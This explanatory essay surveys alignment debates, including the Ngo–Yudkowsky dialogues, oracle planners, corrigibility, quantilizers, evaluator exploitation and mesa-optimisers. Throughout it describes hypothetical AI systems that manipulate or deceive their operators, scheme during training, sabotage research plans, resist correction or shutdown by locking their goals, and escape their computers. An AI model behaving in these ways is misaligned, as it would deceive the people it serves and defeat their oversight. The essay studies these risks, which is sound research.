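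One commenter replied that somebody would have to turn that request into a precise criterion, which would leave out something people care about. Another imagined asking for a plan to build tiny robots and described two possible accidents. The plan might be a booby trap that people couldn't tell apart from a real plan, or the system might break out of its computer while searching. Bostrom had raised a similar worry about a program that plans how to carry out its own search. Both accidents could happen without anyone adding code, but only in a system that has more than the hospital program's fixed list of plans and single score.

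### Short plans and 99 per cent of the effort

Just before Soares spoke, Ngo had begun to describe a planner trained to output only the broad outlines of a plan. He thought of a plan as having a part that helps the people who carry it out and a part that works against them. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part, and hoping to keep only the good. Ngo said he didn't think the parts could be separated either, but one might be much larger than the other.

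Yudkowsky replied that people draw this distinction, but the AI need not. For an outcome pump set to produce paperclips, he said, making paperclips and deceiving the people next to the machine are both outputs that result in more paperclips. Ngo maintained that the two could still differ a lot in some cases, for instance if developers trained a system that was allowed to give only a short, high-level description of its plan.

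In response, Yudkowsky wrote a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" It is short, high-level and perfectly safe, but useless. He said the danger comes from how hard a system has to work to find the plan, and asked what short plan could save the world but be too difficult for people to have already thought of.

The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much search produced it. "Close the evening clinics" might be the result of comparing two plans or a million. But a short answer leaves less room for harmful details, which is why Armstrong and O'Rorke had their oracle choose from a fixed list. The managers fill in the rest themselves and can notice if something seems wrong. This works for a waiting list because the managers know how to run a hospital, but it works much less well for a molecular machine. When Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the debate in November 2021,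 Yudkowsky said that the instructions for building such a machine would run to megabytes, and no human could check what they all did. How much safety a short plan offers therefore depends on whether people can supply the missing details.

Ngo then asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99 per cent of its time on the task and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He was asking about systems capable of research beyond human ability, not about unlimited intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. To be safe, he said, the system would have to spend so little time on this that it never completed the thought.

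If the design takes as much thinking as an engineer does in 50 years, 1 per cent of it is six months. A capable system might need far less than that to find a way to kill someone, so the small percentage is not very reassuring. However, Yudkowsky had changed the example from manipulation to murder. Ngo's 1 per cent was for manipulation, which could mean choosing flattering words for the summary of an otherwise good plan. Six months of thought about presentation could still do serious damage, but the danger depends on the aim of the effort as well as the amount.

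Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as believing that no training method would produce the 99-to-1 split. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying he believed this only of the methods people would come up with first, in the short time before someone else destroyed the world. He repeatedly said that very little is impossible for someone who knows enough about how to design minds.

Ngo suggested that developers ask how much extra reward a system gets from learning to model people, compared with getting better at engineering. If it gets very little, training puts little pressure on the system to learn about people. Yudkowsky replied that nuclear reactors never helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet selection for making axes and scheming against rivals produced brains that could design them. Ngo thought this happened partly because genes carry so little knowledge from one generation to the next. Each person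 has to relearn nearly everything, which favours a general ability to learn. A neural network keeps what it has learned in its weights, so it is under less pressure of that kind.

The discussion then turned to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which is very good at one scientific problem and doesn't plan against anyone. Ngo asked how designing molecular machines was different. Yudkowsky thought their disagreement might depend on the answer. If the design needed no new kind of thinking, a successor to AlphaFold 2 might do it and be no more dangerous than AlphaFold 2. He didn't believe that it could, but he thought an engineering system too narrow to understand people was one of the more plausible lucky surprises.

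### Reasoning about consequences and being a consequentialist

In his summary of 10 September, Ngo proposed defining a consequentialist as something that has problem-solving skills and also uses them to choose actions that achieve goals. By this definition, the hypothetical planner reasons about consequences but is not a consequentialist. Yudkowsky applied the word to the work of planning itself, so in his usage any system that finds effective plans is doing something consequentialist.

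Giving each meaning its own name resolves some of the disagreement. Ngo and Yudkowsky both thought that a good planner has to search for paths to outcomes. They disagreed about how often training that produces this skill would also produce a system that uses it to pursue its own goals. Ngo's definition makes that question easier to ask, but it leaves out a danger that Yudkowsky's usage highlights, which is that people can carry out a harmful plan even if the planner has no goal in the real world. Below the transcript, one commenter replied "Understand the work before understanding the engines" to another who had tried to separate outcome pumps from systems that evaluate their options internally.

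On 12 September, Soares extended Yudkowsky's analogy between good plans and lasers. A laser's light waves line up, so the beam can hit a small, distant target. The steps of a plan that works also reinforce one another, while a bad plan might trade five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges. Soares thought that a plan for something as difficult as saving the world would also have to correct for whatever got in the way, like a laser that refocuses in fog and finds a route around mirrors. But people who switch the AI off or change its goal are obstacles too, like the fog and the mirrors, and developers want plans that overcome every obstacle except those people. Yudkowsky called the fog and mirrors a good analogy for why it is hard to make a powerful planner corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown.

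A printed plan can resist correction too. Suppose plan A brings the waiting list down to 3,900 if Saturday operations continue, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the hospital's board will cancel them, which would leave the list at 5,000. The average is then

0.7 × 3,900 + 0.3 × 5,000 = 4,230

Another version of plan A begins by signing a contract that the board can't cancel, so the list is certain to reach 3,900. A program that scores only the waiting list will print this version, even though it has no goal of controlling the board and no way to sign anything. It can find this plan only if its world model includes the board and its list of options includes such a contract. A manager could spot the contract and cross it out, at least in a plan this simple.

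Soares guessed that Ngo understood all this and perhaps accepted it, but that Ngo doubted saving the world would require such good plans, since systems such as AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold had achieved a great deal without them. Soares himself expected systems built from shallow patterns to be too weak either to save the world or to destroy it.

### Whether the target or the plan is the problem

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, summarised the debate for his newsletter in November 2021 and asked both men to check it. He thought that a system that only states plans would have to be more intelligent to cause a disaster than one that also executes them. To cause extinction, its plans would have to be too complicated for the people carrying them out to realise where they led. Yudkowsky replied that this would be no significant improvement if people were meant to use the plans to save the world.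 He said that plans too weak for that would be safe only because they could do so little.

In the discussion that followed, Shah asked whether Soares or Yudkowsky, with enhanced intelligence, could write a plan to help an alien civilisation improve its world while accepting the aliens' corrections. Soares said he could but wouldn't be motivated to. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about fictional aliens who eat their babies. He said he could help them on their own terms if someone paid him enough, but otherwise wouldn't want to because he would rather they stopped eating their babies.

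Shah inferred that a plan is dangerous only if whatever produces it has bad motives, and asked why people couldn't build a planner without such motives. Soares answered that aiming the powerful optimiser is the hard part. If he were given an optimiser that only produced plans for reaching a given goal in a corrigible way, he would consider the alignment problem mostly solved. He still thought that withholding the ability to execute plans helped only very slightly by itself.

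Shah then explained that he had misread Yudkowsky as saying that any plan capable of building molecular machines is dangerous, whatever its source. That seemed to him obviously false if the planner is well motivated. He now understood Yudkowsky to mean that reading the plan adds no safety, because a superintelligence with the wrong goal would choose a plan that looked convincing and still served that goal.

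His first reading was understandable, because Soares had written in September that a plan able to force history into a narrow range of outcomes is scary regardless of its source. The two statements are compatible if "scary" means powerful enough to be disastrous when the target is wrong. The source then matters a great deal, because it determines the target. Whether reading a plan adds safety depends on how well people can check it. Managers can catch a bad contract in a hospital plan, so reading it helps. They could not check megabytes of instructions for a molecular machine, so they would have to trust whatever wrote them.

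Shah and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how training on easy cases would carry over to dangerous ones. Shah imagined people rating an AI's replies to messages, in situations where it was too weak to fool them, and hoping that it would learn good behaviour in general. He considered this neither clearly safe nor clearly unsafe. Yudkowsky expected the system's ability to optimise to carry over to new situations without its corrigibility.

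A reader of the September transcript had questioned why training should affect competence and good intentions differently. If rewarding competent answers produces competence beyond what people can follow, the reader argued, then rewarding well-meant answers should produce good intentions that are also beyond what people can follow. Someone replied in the thread that almost any complicated, long-term reward favours competence, while very few favour exactly the values people want. A system trained on a slightly wrong reward still gains skill, but it may learn to satisfy whatever produces the reward. The first reader found this largely convincing, though neither cited an experiment.

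### What each side expected in 2021

Later in September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much to rely on such abstract arguments. Ngo pointed out that Yudkowsky had once given great weight to AI that improves its own design, and that deep learning had then produced powerful systems by a different route. He thought arguments about consequentialism might prove similarly incomplete. Yudkowsky replied that his older argument had not been wrong about its own subject, and that something else had happened first. Ngo answered that a forecast of extinction also needs the premise that nothing else will happen first.

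Ngo then asked what successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory, expected utility, had made in advance. Roughly, the theory is that an agent weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely the outcome is. Yudkowsky offered the predictions that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo found these too easy, since many theories would be consistent with them. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence for a simple theory often looks like common sense, and that natural selection and humans were the only two major examples of general optimisation available.

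Ngo's complaint seems fair as it applies to confidence. The examples show that expected utility describes some human behaviour, which few would deny, but the dispute about planners depends on how early in its development a trained network would start to behave this way, and the examples don't show that. Yudkowsky did make one relevant prediction, that a large network trained until it could solve many new kinds of problem would weigh outcomes by value and probability and use those weights to divide limited resources between competing plans.

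The participants also stated other expectations about AI:

| Subject | Yudkowsky or Soares | Ngo or Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of GPT-3 | Probably not enough by themselves for AGI (Yudkowsky) | GPT-3 is some evidence that reasoning can come without much agency (Ngo) |
| Order of abilities | Systems that learn to do sufficiently superhuman work will tend to generalise to taking over the world (Yudkowsky) | AI will probably be strongly superhuman at understanding the world before it is so at seeking power (Ngo) |
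| Path to strong planning | A marked shift, after which plans become deep enough to be dangerous (Soares) | Shallow rules of thumb become gradually less shallow (Shah) |
| Time from roughly human-level AGI to AGI that could destroy the world | Less than five years (Yudkowsky) | No figure |

Yudkowsky thought a dangerous system would probably have a search that people could deepen by adding computing power, as with MuZero but not GPT-3. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies sold self-driving cars commercially, and put the chance of rescue by some unforeseen "miracle" below 10 per cent. Ngo gave fewer dates and figures. In his 2022 interview with Filan, he described agency as a set of sliders, which fits his earlier view that a system can have a little agency.

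The disagreement over how strong planning will develop affects how much researchers can learn from existing systems. If planning ability grows gradually, they can test safety methods on weaker planners and adjust them as planners improve. If it shifts sharply, methods that worked before the shift may fail after it, when mistakes would do much more harm. Shah suspected that he was less pessimistic than Soares and Yudkowsky in large part because he thought experiments on controllable systems would be informative about superintelligent ones. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach something. The researchers who hoped to make major progress on AI in a single summer in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it.

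## Whether the danger lies in the plans themselves, from 2022

The conversations of 2021 left many readers unsure why a planner with no goals of its own would be dangerous. Raemon, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, discussed this with John Wentworth and published a partly fictionalised version of their conversation, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022). In it, Wentworth argues that the danger is in the plans themselves, because most plans that would achieve something very difficult would also harm people, regardless of what found them or whether it had goals.

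### Every plan that would cure cancer

Raemon had guessed that the problem was learned optimisers. An AI trained to do something hard would develop an inner search with the wrong goal. Wentworth thought this was only one place where the problem appears. He asked Raemon to imagine a list of all the possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. His argument has four steps:

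1. The number of possible plans is exponentially large, and most of them don't work.
2. Most of the plans that do work involve acquiring resources and choosing actions for their results, because these help with almost any goal.
3. Most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to human values. It takes few bits to specify a process that pursues an outcome efficiently, but many bits to specify what people care about.
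4. A search for a plan that works will therefore probably return an unfriendly one, unless something else in the search rules those out.

Nobody in this argument acts on a plan, yet an oracle that honestly prints the top of the list would print something dangerous. Raemon imagined a researcher who reads the plans and throws away the unfriendly ones, but pointed out that she might not be able to recognise them and might have to read a great many plans before reaching a good one. Wentworth suspected that people picture an oracle printing 100 plans of which about half are reasonable.

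The third step is weaker than it looks, because a plan can be harmless without containing any description of human values. The recipe for a drug that kills tumour cells and spares other cells contains nothing about freedom or friendship. A plan needs to include values only if it leaves decisions to something that will face choices the plan's author didn't foresee. The argument is more convincing for long, open-ended plans than for recipes.

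Saying "most" plans also requires a way of weighting them, since there are infinitely many if they can be any length. One commenter suggested that Wentworth's claim should be about most *simple* plans that work. For every plan to build a powerful optimiser and give it the problem, there is another, perhaps enormously long, that lists each step the optimiser would have taken.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave a version of the argument in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He imagined drawing a random plan from all possible written plans, weighted by length, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software). He thought that pressing a button to execute the plan would very probably kill everyone. The plan would have to build up enough knowledge and technology to do many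 other dangerous things. It would also be more likely to succeed if it took control of resources and removed threats, and humans are both a resource and a threat.

No developer draws plans this way, and the method of drawing affects the answer. If each extra bit of length halves a plan's chance of selection, adding 20 bits of precautions makes a plan about a million times less likely to be selected. Bensinger claimed that machine learning was on track to produce things more like random plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he conceded in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation. He argued that people trust plans because the plans they know are weak and come from human brains. That is a good reason not to assume that an AI's plans will be safe, but it doesn't establish that they would be lethal.

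A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* objected to describing training as a random draw from all the networks that perform well, because gradient descent favours simple networks and so draws from a much smaller set. Bensinger was describing plans rather than networks, and a simple network could still write harmful plans. But the objection does mean that nobody can infer how a trained system will behave by counting all the networks that perform well.

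### What the user forgot to ask

A plan can also be dangerous without gathering any power. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and the world gets clean power. But he never thinks to ask whether people could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and soon anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home. The model would have answered correctly if he had asked.

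The model in this story is honest and pursues no goals, so tests for deception or hidden goals would find nothing wrong with it. The harm comes from what the request leaves out. A hospital manager knows to ask about overtime and patient deaths because those problems have occurred in hospitals before, but nobody has a similar list for a new technology. A standing request to report every serious side effect would help, since the model has that information, but only to the extent that its standard for "serious" matched the user's.

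### From chess to the galaxy

In a comment on Raemon's dialogue, Ngo kept the argument but replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The conclusion is clearly false for chess, because programs already beat grandmasters without seizing anything, but he was willing to grant it for taking over the galaxy. It starts to hold somewhere between those two tasks, and the dialogue does not show whether it holds for curing cancer.

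People need a lot of agency to do medical research, but Ngo thought this was poor evidence that machines would too, because evolution did not prepare people well for many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers can beat them so easily at chess. He thought a system might be better than people at curing cancer while being less agentic. He also found it suspicious that Yudkowsky drew the line between safe and dangerous work with most people on one side and Einstein on the other.

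One commenter answered that safety depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, while founding a company is hard and involves people at every step. Ngo thought this made sense, but asked why danger should begin with AI that can do tasks of that difficulty rather than tasks half or ten times as hard.

Others replied that chess is safe only because programmers can describe every legal position and move, and the program considers nothing else. One of them imagined asking a more general oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle advises the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that his opponent knows about his affair, and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a highly intelligent and agentic system might do such things. But he argued that such a system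 would misbehave on almost any task, so the example doesn't help much in judging the cancer case. He wanted to know how agentic the *first* system able to do each task would have to be.

Another commenter placed the threshold at the point where a system capable of the task could also think of betraying its builders. A narrow program might make a billion dollars on the stock market, but a company that has to sell a real product against strong competitors needs a system that can outwit people, and it is a short step from outwitting competitors to outwitting humans in general. The commenter added that a system might take this step and still be too weak to win.

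None of these answers shows where cancer falls on the scale, though a developer can at least examine isolation before running a search. Isolation depends partly on the form the answer must take. If the answer must be a chemical mixture that doctors inject into a patient, one commenter pointed out, a mixture containing tiny robots that seize power and then research a cure would technically qualify. But it would need an enormous number of coordinated parts, so such mixtures make up a much smaller share of the possibilities than real cures do. A typical bad mixture would kill the patient along with the cancer. If the answer must be a program running on a server, it can't reach a patient without first gaining influence over people or equipment, and seeking more influence is then a smaller step. The same disease can therefore fall on either side of Ngo's line. The commenter still expected economic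 pressure to push developers towards the more general kind of answer.

### Plans too large to write down

Soares's reply to the dialogue began with the size of plans. A scientist who plans a series of experiments has to allow for every possible result. If each experiment has three possible results and each calls for a different next step, a plan for 20 experiments has 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion. Surprising results may also require a new theory, so the planner would have to work out the right theories in advance, even for results that never occur. The instruction "do the experiment, think about the result, and continue" is far shorter, and Soares described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

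He concluded that an oracle given a hard enough task can produce only four kinds of output. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time or memory. It can print a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold. Or it can request new observations at every step and return one action at a time, probably one that nobody can interpret. The first two are useless. With the others, people have to trust whatever does the reasoning during the plan, and calling the system an oracle doesn't make that any easier.

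A long exchange followed about whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion. If each of 40 moves is 98% predictable, the whole line of play has only a 45% chance of going as written. One commenter searched records of real games for a well-known opening with the most predictable moves, and found that the chance of still being on the expected path fell to 20% after six moves. The person who had suggested a book of forced moves gave up on that approach, but both of them still thought a perfect book might teach someone chess much faster than existing books do.

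Soares did not think all useful plans were like this. He said a cure for cancer might come from a huge amount of fast trial and error, with no reasoner in the plan. He knew of no pivotal act that seemed that easy, though he encouraged people to look for one. His argument therefore covers tasks where each step depends on results that nobody can predict.

Veedrac, another pseudonymous writer, describes such an answer in a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). A user asks a powerful language model how to get a very large number of paperclips. The model only produces text, and has no wish for paperclips or anything else. The text that best answers the question is a short program that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out. When the user runs the program, the result is an agent, although the developers never built one and the model itself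 took no action.

This is the "one line of outer shell command" from 2021, except that here the line is part of the plan. A user who reads the program can see that it runs in a loop, so the simplest precaution is not to execute code that calls the model. That precaution is harder to follow if such programs are the only answers that work well. The story also assumes that the model chooses its text based on how well it would work. A model that imitates what people write would suggest a loop only about as often as people do, at least until someone trains it to be more effective.

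### What counting can show

The list-of-plans argument uses the number of possibilities of each kind to predict what a search will find. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against this type of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They disputed a claim about scheming, which means behaving well during training in order to gain power later. The claim was that many goals would give a system a reason to scheme and few would not, so training will probably produce a schemer.

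Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network sees 1,000 of the hospital's 1,024 plans, each labelled with whether it shortens the waiting list, and then has to label the other 24. There are 2^24, or nearly 17 million, ways to label those 24 plans, all of which fit the training data equally well. Only one is completely right, and the average one gets 12 plans wrong. By that reasoning, the network should do no better than guessing at random. Real networks often do far better on examples they haven't seen, because training does not make every labelling that fits the data equally likely.

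The objection partly applies to plans. Even if most plans that work are hostile, it doesn't follow that an AI's plan will probably be hostile, because a trained planner doesn't choose evenly among the plans that work. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing starts with plans much like those people write, and few of these involve seizing the world's resources.

But the example of the network shows only that training strongly favours some solutions over others, not that it favours harmless plans. Searching also changes the odds of getting a harmful plan. If a developer has the model write a million plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, that plan may be very unlike a typical human plan. The disagreement then depends on how often harmful plans turn up before any selection and how strongly the search selects.

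### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, had already proposed a planner in which both quantities are explicit, called a quantilizer, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan appearing before any selection by score and might reflect how likely a person would be to carry it out. It ranks the plans by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution. When *q* is 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

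The draw multiplies the probability of each plan in the top fraction by 1/*q* and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. No plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so adding up the harmful plans gives

chance of harm ≤ (1/*q*) × chance of harm in the base distribution

Choosing from the top fraction *q* applies log2(1/*q*) bits of selection, so *b* bits multiply the chance of harm by at most 2^*b*. The same limit applies to the expected value of any cost that is never negative. In MIRI's example, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of actions has an expected cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times.

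Suppose that six of the hospital's eight best plans shorten the waiting list by striking patients off it, through some unlucky combination of booking rules, and that no other plan does. A program that picks uniformly at random from all 1,024 plans strikes patients off 0.6% of the time. A quantilizer that draws from the top eight, which takes 7 bits, strikes them off 75% of the time. This equals the limit, 128 × 6/1,024, because all the harmful plans are in the top eight.

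Now replace the even draw with plans that the managers might write, and suppose that only 1 in 10,000 of these would strike patients off. The limits are much lower:

| Bits of selection | Limit if 6 in 1,024 plans are harmful | Limit if 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.08% |
| 7 | 75% | 1.28% |
| 10 | none | 10.2% |
| 13 | none | 82% |
| 14 | none | none |

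Bensinger's random plan resembles the result of a search that draws evenly from all plans and then selects heavily. The limit is worthless for such a search. Ngo's hope that some important task needs only a modest improvement on human work corresponds to the upper part of the last column. Nobody knows how much selection a cure for cancer would take, or what the base rate of harmful plans would be. If one in a million of the plans that researchers would write leads to a cure, finding it takes about 20 bits of selection, and the limit then guarantees nothing even if only 1 in 10,000 plans is harmful. The lack of a guarantee does not make harm likely. In the hospital example, the likelihood of harm would depend on whether striking patients off the list helped a plan to rank highest.

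Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, worked out when such a planner is better than a maximiser or an imitator. He separated the score that the designers write down from hidden effects that they leave out. Designers may forget to mention a possible harm, but they are unlikely to forget one that they often cause themselves. So he assumed that the average hidden harm in the base distribution is at most some number *k*. If hidden effects can only be harmful, a quantilizer guarantees

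average value ≥ average score of the top fraction − *k*/*q*

Suppose that the average hidden harm in the managers' own plans is as bad as adding two patients to the list. With invented figures for how much each top fraction shortens the list, the guarantees are as follows:

| Fraction *q* | Average reduction in the list | Largest average hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 100 | 2 | 98 |
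| 1/8 | 600 | 16 | 584 |
| 1/128 | 1,040 | 256 | 784 |
| 1/1,024 | 1,100 | 2,048 | −948 |

Selecting the top 1/128 gives the best guarantee here. Going further adds 60 patients to the average reduction but multiplies the possible hidden harm by eight. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher score for the same limit on hidden harm. Carey notes that a maximiser that instead gets a bonus for choosing plans that resemble human ones still tends to settle on one fixed plan, which could contain all the hidden harm.

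The guarantee fails if hidden effects can also be very good. Suppose that 1% of the managers' plans would accidentally save 1,000 lives and another 1% would accidentally kill 1,000 people. The average hidden effect is zero, so the managers' record looks harmless. But a quantilizer might select the deadly plans and drop the life-saving ones. Carey concluded that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation is safe, and that imitation can at best produce human-quality plans faster. He left open whether any important task meets the conditions under which quantilizing does better, and thought this was mainly a question for experiments.

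MIRI acknowledged that repeated use causes further problems. Suppose the hospital lets a quantilizer choose from the top 10% of options every week, and 1 in 10,000 of the managers' options would cause a disaster. Each of the quantilizer's choices may then carry a risk of 1 in 1,000. Over ten years of independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster could reach about 41%, compared with 5% for the managers. A harm that requires five particular choices in a row could become 100,000 times as likely as it would be with the managers choosing.

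The design does address one old worry about systems that aim for "good enough", that they might get there by building a maximiser. If people would almost never do that, the base distribution gives it a tiny probability, and a quantilizer can raise that probability by at most a fixed factor. The same applies to the looping program in Veedrac's story. How much protection this gives depends on the base distribution. By 2026 many programmers routinely write loops that call language models, so such a program would no longer be rare in a distribution based on what people do.

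### Judging plans that nobody could have written

A quantilizer limits the search. The alternative is to search as hard as necessary and rely on people to reject bad plans. Alexander Turner, who led the earlier work on power-seeking, argued against this in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). A system that searches for plans an evaluator will rate highly is also searching for plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes, and a wider search finds more of them. Turner thought it better to develop a system that aims for the outcome itself and uses evaluations in its thinking than one that aims for a high rating.

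Suppose a program writes plans for a manager who judges them well, except that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but looks better to her than any real solution. If the program writes ten plans and she picks the one she likes best, there is a 0.1% chance that she picks one of these harmful plans. If the program searches a million plans for the one she would like best, about 100 of them will be harmful in this way, and she will almost certainly get one, even though her judgement is just as good as before.

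Commenters on Raemon's dialogue argued about whether good judgement is enough to find good plans when they are rare. One asked why it matters whether good plans make up 1% of the total or 0.00000001%, since this is only the difference between 7 bits and 33. The commenter argued that anyone who can tell good plans from bad can train a network to imitate those judgements and then use it to direct a search. Another replied that if judging a plan takes ten hours of thought, a person would need about 100,000 years to find a single good example. That figure assumed the person would judge 100 million plans. If only 0.00000001% of plans are good, the person would have to judge about ten billion, which would take over 11 million years.

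The first commenter answered that judges do more than say yes or no. In an earlier experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing pairs of attempts, so they could reward improvement long before any attempt succeeded. Judges could also mark which part of a plan was bad. The other commenter accepted that this helped but doubted that it would be enough, because it is very hard to build a self-driving car that never crashes even though crashes are easy to recognise. The first commenter thought that the requirement was probably between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, and that the obstacle was engineering and cost.

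Comparison helps when a partly good plan resembles a good one, as half a backflip does. It is less useful for finding a hidden flaw, because a plan with one fatal step may look almost identical to one without it. A third commenter pointed out that any check that sometimes passes harmful plans has a limit. If there are 10,000 harmful plans for every good one, and a careful reader wrongly passes 1% of the harmful ones, 100 harmful plans remain for each good one. A second reader with the same error rate would reduce this to one if the two readers' mistakes were independent. If both miss the same things because they had the same training, the second reader removes none of the 100.

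Research plans are much harder to judge than formal proofs, even after they fail, because most honest plans fail too. Suppose that 80% of honest research plans fail, while a planner with the objective of wasting its users' time could make all of its plans fail. One failure then multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.25, and five in a row multiply them by about three. If each attempt takes six months, the users will have spent two and a half years getting this weak evidence.

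## What it means for cognition to be directable, from 2019

Users who cannot check a plan have to trust that the planner had the right objective. But training may leave a network with an objective that nobody chose, or with no single objective at all. From 2019, researchers tried to work out what it would take to direct such a system.

### When training produces its own search

In the maze example, a network that learns to search for red objects is a learned optimiser, or what Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Gradient descent searches through possible weights, and the resulting network searches through possible plans:

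chosen weights = the weights whose plans score highest on the training objective

chosen plan = the plan that scores highest on the network's own objective

Developers write the training objective, but training affects the network's own objective only through the plans that objective produces. Any objective can survive training if the plans that rank highest under it also score well on the training objective. In one of the paper's examples, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the light comes on ten seconds later. Developers who reward light from the lamp could get a network that maximises light or one that maximises button presses, and the two would behave identically in training.

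Hubinger and colleagues also imagined cleaning robots that go wrong after training. One aims to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, so when it gets the chance it scatters the dust and sweeps again. Another aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, and vacuums the soil out of a potted plant. A third aims to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans only because it mistakenly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed, so a more accurate world model would make it stop cleaning, even though its objective hasn't changed.

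Training may even favour such stand-ins because they take less computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which is much more complicated than disliking pain. Similarly, a network that pursues a convenient stand-in can spend more of its computation on finding good plans.

Whether training produces a search at all may depend on how varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training can apply *P* bits of optimisation across *N* situations, each of which needs a different policy. Building a search that applies *x* bits to any situation costs *f*(*x*) bits, and training divides the rest among the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

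(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build. If the system serves 10 hospitals, training can tune its behaviour by 100 bits for each hospital, or use all 1,000 bits to build a search that applies 20 bits to each, so tuning is better. With 100 hospitals, search is better, because tuning provides only 10 bits for each while the search still provides 20. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. They wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that nobody knew whether future ones would.

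"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguished outer alignment, which means making the training objective match what the developers want, from inner alignment, which means making the network's own objective match the training objective. Suppose hospital managers find a perfect measure of patients' health and train a network on it. If health and short waiting lists always went together in training, the network could learn to pursue short lists instead. Directing a system is therefore a separate problem from choosing its goal.

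### A tangle instead of a goal slot

Soares had often said that most of the alignment problem is pointing powerful cognition at anything at all, not deciding where to point it. Some readers took him to mean that any practical AI would be neatly organised around one objective, and that the challenge was putting the right one into this "goal slot". He denied claiming this in MIRI's *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023).

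He expects the first minds people build to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess", with no separate goal that the rest of the system serves. Such a system's eventual behaviour would depend on how it reflects on itself and resolves the tensions between its parts.

For example, a network that runs the hospital's bookings might learn to fill empty theatre slots, avoid complaints and shorten the waiting list. These habits usually lead to the same action, such as offering a cancelled slot to a waiting patient. Suppose the managers then ask the network to plan the next ten years of surgery. Keeping the theatres as full as possible might now mean performing unnecessary operations, and minimising the waiting list might mean turning patients away. The network has to resolve these conflicts somehow, and the habit that most influenced its weekly bookings may not be the one that most influences the plan.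 An engineer who wanted to replace the network's goal would find only the habits and whatever resolves the conflicts between them.

Soares separately believes that a full superintelligence will have resolved most of its conflicts and will act as though it has one particular goal. He guesses that it will also have a tidy internal structure, perhaps with something like the goal slot that the developers' initial system lacked. But by then it would not let people change the goal, just as the connected hospital program would lock its own file.

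In his view, building even a rough goal slot that stays stable while the system operates and reflects would require mastery of cognition. He thinks developers are very unlikely to gain that mastery if they look for any way to build a mind, without favouring designs that are easier to understand and aim.

Soares wrote the post to correct a misunderstanding and did not argue for these beliefs in it. His prediction of a tangle is plausible, because gradient descent rewards good outputs whether or not the network keeps its goals separate from its other parts. His prediction about superintelligence is harder to assess. People can reflect on their values for decades and still have conflicting ones, though they cannot rewrite their own brains.

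### The diamond maximiser

Soares gave an older puzzle as an example of the problem he had in mind. The puzzle, *Diamond maximizer*, is to describe a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if it ran on an unrealistically large but finite computer. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and the score is roughly the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state. The puzzle removes the limits of real computers and the difficulty of describing human values, so it should be easy if those are the only obstacles to alignment.

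Ontology identification remains a major difficulty. The objective refers to carbon atoms, but the program has to work out for itself what the world is made of. Its designers have to specify in advance which part of its world model counts as carbon, even though the model may describe matter in terms they never anticipated. If the program later discovers a deeper theory of physics, the original definition may no longer match anything in the model.

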